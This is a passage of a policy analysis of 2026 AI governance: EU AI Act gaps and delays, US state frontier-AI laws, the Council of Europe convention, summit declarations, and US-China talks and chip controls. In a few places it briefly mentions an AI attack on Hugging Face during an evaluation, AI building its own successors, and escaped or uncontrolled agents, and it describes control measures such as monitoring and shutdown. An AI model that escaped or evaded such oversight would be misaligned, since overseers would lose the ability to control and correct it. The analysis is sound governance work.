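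The Commission must also consider how the US government would respond. Soares recounts that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. The threat of a fine is weak if the resulting tariffs would hurt Europe more than the safety gains would help it, even if the law is sound.

The Act also covers few of the models that developers keep to themselves. Its duties apply to models on the EU market or being prepared for it, and its definition excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. A company could largely avoid the Act if it used its best model in-house to build a better one and never sold it in Europe. This is a serious gap, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation and Amodei's main worry is AI that builds its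 successors.

### How competition weakened part of the Act

In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties through a package of amendments called the Omnibus. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products moved back a year, to August 2028. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* links the original proposal to pressure from business and the EU's wish to stay competitive, particularly with the US.

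The delay removes the law's direct effect for 16 months on a company that would have had to change its practice in August 2026. Competition probably explains part of the delay, but the Commission also acted because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Omnibus did, however, keep the August 2026 date for enforcing the frontier duties, and it added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

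The delay still shows that competition can weaken a law, much as it can a company's promise. Anthropic rewrote its policy because it did not expect its rivals to match it, and European governments worried that their companies would fall behind less regulated ones. A legislature takes longer than a company to change course and must do so in public, which gives the rule's supporters time to resist.

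### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 impose most of their duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and earn over $500 million a year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | The same, in more detail | Publish it and follow it |
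| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The frameworks and model reports copy what leading companies already did. CSIS finds that the bills that passed typically mirror industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits, then removed the requirement. The laws that survived are therefore a biased sample, much like the treaties Downs and colleagues described.

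These laws make a company's framework legally binding, but in California the company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent this. The law may encourage vaguer promises, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for wording it cautiously. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing.

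California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This covers some of the in-house activity that the EU's rules mostly miss. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that officials will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions to discover violations. California's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion.

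The yearly audit in Illinois clearly goes beyond general practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed zero for internal audit. Illinois will require an auditor who has no financial interest in the developer and whose payment does not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The White House accord has no such requirement.

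These audits check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Anthropic already has a yearly review of that kind, so the law would mainly make its review more independent and more public. If the White House accord works, its signatories will have had outside auditors for a year by 2028, and the Illinois law will add less for them than it now appears to. The law could add a great deal if the accord loses force.

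The Illinois audits may never happen, though. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court and wants Congress to replace those laws with a light national framework. A federal law could cancel the audits or extend them to the whole country.

The thresholds also limit which developers these laws reach. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of three is probably too low, because developers often keep their training compute secret. A foreign company with a powerful model and modest revenue could avoid most of the duties in the state laws and still be subject to the EU's.

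### The binding treaty that already exists

Unlike these other arrangements, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is legally binding between states. Its parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* mentions transparency and oversight duties, including identifying AI-generated content, and a duty to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions. The signatories include the EU, the US, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026).

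Signing the convention doesn't bind a state to these duties. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua (2026) reported that the European Parliament voted in spring 2026 for the EU to join, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The EU's member governments still had to give their final approval.

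The convention exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same rules or take other suitable measures.

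The convention requires governments to "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures, so a state whose laws are already good enough doesn't have to change them. The EU can cite the AI Act as meeting this requirement. No party has to make a frontier developer test a model, admit an evaluator or delay a release, and the convention provides for reports and meetings but no penalties. Its depth is close to zero when measured against what frontier developers would do anyway.

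The convention could matter more in countries without AI laws. North Macedonia signed it in May 2026 and plans to review its laws and align them with the convention before ratifying. Its justice minister particularly welcomed states' freedom to adapt the measures to their own systems, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk (2026). If the review leads to new protections, an assessor who starts measuring at ratification will miss them.

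## Judging agreements between governments on AI

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty on AI. All other AI agreements between governments since 2023 are voluntary, and most don't specify anything a frontier developer should do.

| Agreement | Duty | Parties | Verification | Enforcement | Did practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Study risks together | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None | None | Not through its text |
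| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Work out shared risk thresholds by the next summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China | None | None | No thresholds followed |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Share testing methods | Nine countries and the EU | None | None | Yes, more governments can test models |
| Paris statement, 2025 | General principles | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | None | None | No sign of it |
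| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | General principles | Over 80 states and organisations | None | None | No sign of it |
| Call by 22 leaders, September 2026 | Requests to companies and governments | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | None | Too early to tell |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Outside evaluation, incident alerts, ways to stop a model | Six states, seven companies and other groups | Outside experts, on unstated terms | None announced | Too early to tell |
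| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Contact each other about serious incidents | US and China | None | None | Not working by mid-November |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | Keep humans in military decisions, draw up guardrails | US and China | None described | None described | No sign of it |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a declaration, the governments there said that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to study the risks together. A developer could have ignored the declaration without putting its government in breach.

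Governments came closest to taking on a real duty at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Ministers said they would work out shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the next summit. This promise is easy to test because it had a clear subject and a date. The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds, and no government faced consequences for that.

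The signatories of the Paris statement instead wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, and the market to be less concentrated, according to Europe 1's *61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA «ouverte»*. The statement itself, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civilian AI, like the earlier summit texts. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported slightly fewer signatories than Europe 1, but neither list included the US or the UK. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

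The US signed again in New Delhi a year later, alongside China. The number of signatories had almost tripled since Bletchley, but governments still had no shared thresholds. Similarly, Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties predicts that an agreement will have many members when it adds little.

### What the summits left behind

The first summit also led governments to set up bodies that outlasted the declaration. Britain and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of the meeting, and Japan, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. That November, ten members formed an international network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

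The summit probably doesn't deserve credit for all of this. Britain had funded a government taskforce on frontier AI earlier in 2023, and the institute grew out of it. It is harder to know what the US would have done without the summit, because an approaching summit gives governments a reason to announce something. Summits more likely influenced the countries that joined later, since several had no comparable body and had just promised in Seoul to cooperate on testing.

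The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It reviews the evidence on what AI can do and how well safeguards work. It doesn't recommend particular policies, and no developer has to act on it. It could help negotiators by giving them the same account of the evidence to start from. In their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both sides agree on the danger, but the US and China do not.

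An agreement that imposes no duties can raise standards later if it increases the number of people who can test models. Suppose a government wants to require outside tests of 12 new models a year, and each model takes five specialists six weeks. That is 360 weeks of work a year, enough for eight specialists working 45 weeks each. In 2023 few governments employed eight people who could run such tests, so a law requiring the tests would have been hard to apply. Once an institute has hired and trained its staff, legislators can require the tests by law and expect somebody to carry them out.

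The EU's code of practice makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Each evaluator trained at an institute makes that exception harder to claim. The institutes can also agree on methods, so that a result means the same thing in London and Tokyo and a company can't choose the country with the easiest test.

If a law eventually requires such tests, part of its depth will be due to a non-binding summit declaration. An assessor would struggle to prove this several years later, because companies have been building up their own testing teams for other reasons. Governments can also cut an institute's budget or change its purpose. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and both changes moved the emphasis towards national security. The institutes still depend largely on companies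 agreeing to give them access.

### The call by 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal with 20 other leaders. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has three requests:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
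- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should consider a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds of capability.

The world leaders' call is not binding, although The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes its safety measures that way. It asks companies to adopt "mandatory" testing themselves, but a test is mandatory only if someone else can require it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency and does not say what the thresholds should be. Two years after the Seoul summit, governments were therefore asking for thresholds that many of them had already promised to work out.

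Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the joint statement calling for binding safety measures on frontier AI. Nearly all frontier developers are based in those countries. The signatories still have some power over these developers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. But the statement doesn't mention using either against a developer that refuses to be tested.

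Stubb hopes the US and China will join later. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb would personally like a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would predict such concessions. The organisers made them before the reluctant parties had joined the talks, and they don't yet know whether the concessions will be enough.

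The American position makes this doubtful. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, cites a White House official who said the US would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. A new institution could start without the US, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres where most frontier models are trained.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the US could end reckless behaviour sooner by enforcing existing laws on AI and hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that this needs no new treaty, but the EU's AI law misses many models that companies use only in-house,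 and neither the EU nor the US can easily prosecute a Chinese developer that has no business in their markets. Governments could also enforce existing laws while negotiating an agreement.

On the day of the leaders' call, a UN scientific panel published its first short report, which gives more practical advice. The panel examined the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that existing safeguards were not keeping up with AI agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao, it recommends several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would limit the tools an agent can use, record what it does, monitor its behaviour and be able to cut it off. These measures would be a much better starting point for a duty than the call's general requests, because an inspector could check whether a company has taken each one.

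### The Paris call of November 2026

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris and by video with about 50 people, including heads of government, AI executives and researchers. The resulting Paris call is more detailed than the September one, and companies as well as states signed it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the main commitments.

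Governments, developers and researchers are to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the work of the institutes' network. The evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also want better early warnings of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

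Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. In return, policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Companies might welcome the added legal certainty.

Libnanews (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the seven companies. All four had already signed the EU's code of practice, which requires incident reports and, in most cases, outside evaluation, so the Paris call adds less for them than its list of promises suggests. The public repository is probably the most useful addition, because developers currently publish their results in forms that are hard to compare. If the repository works, it could at least show whether testing gets shorter when competition increases.

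The promise to be able to stop a model requires much more of some companies than others. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can already turn it off. A company such as Mistral, which lets others download the weights of some models, cannot switch off copies on computers it doesn't control. It would have to stop releasing weights, limit the promise to its own servers or find a technical solution that nobody has yet shown to be reliable. How signatories interpret this duty will be important evidence of the agreement's depth.

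dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries were not on that list. Three of the four companies that Libnanews names are American, so they made promises that their government had not endorsed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That view may explain some of her caution, although different approaches would also weaken a common framework.

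The French government announced neither a timetable nor penalties, but the Paris call may still help lead to legislation. In Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron says he wants European regulation and will push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. He also expected companies to accept a separate charter under which experts would examine models before children could use them. A mandatory check before use is a stronger duty than most in the Paris call, though it would apply only to products for children.

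### The US and China from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay with people. Trump discussed the subject with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had given the two governments a more pragmatic framework for talks on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels would achieve.

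Xi's visit to Washington in September produced two more definite results. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and its name for the dialogue includes the term. China's statement referred simply to an AI dialogue.

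The announcement left out most of what officials would need to use the channel. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Arab48 (2026) adds that the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned two risks that such a channel might deal with, namely uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government.

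By mid-November the channel was still not working, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA (2026). Officials were relying mainly on direct contact between senior figures. Since the two governments can already telephone each other, the channel will add something only if it is faster, is staffed at all hours or makes officials report incidents they would otherwise keep to themselves.

A warning system of this kind might not need penalties, just as the rules for emergencies at sea don't, because neither government wants the other to mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Governments would have less incentive to report an incident if doing so would reveal a secret military project or an embarrassing mistake, and those may be the incidents the other side most needs to hear about.

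Bessent said that the November talks would also cover sharing methods for testing advanced AI. This could do more for safety standards than a channel, which would not make a developer more careful even if it worked perfectly. If American and Chinese institutes used the same tests, each government could judge more easily whether the other's developers were being careful. In an assurance game, that information might be enough for both to choose a strict standard.

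Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. The US had not yet published its own account. The next day, Trump and Bessent made more specific claims about joint guardrails and human involvement in military decisions.

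The military promise appears in no written statement, so even its scope is uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that no "major" military operation should begin without one. If only the start of a major operation requires a human, an officer could launch it and let AI drones choose every target. If every decision does, an officer would have to take part in each choice, but it's unclear how closely; someone who approved 100 targets in an hour would have 36 seconds for each.

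The promise may also add little to what the US already does. Since 2012, American military policy has required appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. China's practice is harder to establish from outside, so the promise could require more change there, but that would be equally hard to confirm. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI and does not require frontier developers to test models or hold them back.

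The guardrails could do that, but their content was still undecided when Trump announced them. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Patrick (2026) had reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the US was cutting down the summit's wider agenda. If the US also continues to oppose new oversight bodies, any guardrails will have to rely on existing agencies or on each side's own intelligence. As a first sign of depth, an assessor could look for a text that both governments publish and that names at least one thing a developer has to do differently.

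### Chip controls and the Pax Silica declaration

The Shenzhen talks came at the end of a week in which the US had increased pressure on China. On Sunday 15 November, the State Department announced that the US and nine other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025, had signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains. The nine were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

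Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration commits its members to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and networks. According to VOA, its framework covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, which is separate from how carefully developers test their models. Neither the declaration nor the chip limits is a safety agreement, but both affect the chances of reaching one.

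On the favourable reading, US limits on China's access to advanced chips give the US time and something to bargain with. With fewer of these chips, China will take longer to catch up, so American developers can spend longer on safety. The limits could also lengthen the response window in Gan's model of a pause and give inspectors a realistic chance of discovering a violation in time. The US could later offer to relax the limits in exchange for a stricter standard.

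China does seem to want relief. In the Straits Times report on the chip row, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop export controls from escalating, and that Trump is Xi's best option. Xi received Trump very warmly two days after the new limits, which at least counts against the idea that controls make talks impossible.

But a threat changes behaviour only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving differently. For example, suppose that in the plain race between A and B, A is strict and can impose a penalty of 2 on B.

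| B's choice | B's payoff without controls | If A imposes controls in any case | If A imposes controls only when B is lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lax | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the controls apply whether B is strict or lax, B is worse off but still gains a point by being lax. If they apply only when B is lax, B does better by being strict. The limits of November 2026 look more like the unconditional controls in the middle column. Nobody in Washington said that China could get better chips by testing its models more carefully, and the report links the new limits to divisions within Trump's administration. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the US values the lead for its own sake, China has little reason to believe that safer behaviour would end the controls.

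The unfavourable reading is that the controls deepen the race. The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues suggests offering something to the state that is behind, and the controls do the opposite. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later that month. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in response to the declaration that China opposed closed and exclusive groups. If Beijing sees American safety proposals as another way to hold it back, it will find them harder to accept, whatever they contain.

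China can also respond by making its own chips. Trump conceded this, according to KJZZ, saying that if the US doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent said China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build up its own production. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, China will take a long time to replace the chips it loses to the controls.

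But China's own chip production would make a later agreement harder to verify. When a Chinese company buys American chips or rents them abroad, the seller or the data centre has a record, and the cheapest forms of verification depend on such records. Foreign governments would know much less about chips that China had designed, made and installed at home. Cooperation against smuggling within Pax Silica might improve the count of chips that leave its members, but it would not cover chips made and used within China.

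How the US uses the extra time also matters. A longer lead makes it easier for developers to show restraint, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but no American rule requires them to use the lead for safety. If they use it to get further ahead, the controls will have given China a stronger reason to hurry without making American models any safer. It would be good evidence for the favourable reading if the US offered to relax a specific control in return for a specific safety duty that inspectors could check. Neither government had announced such an offer by the time Trump returned from Shenzhen.
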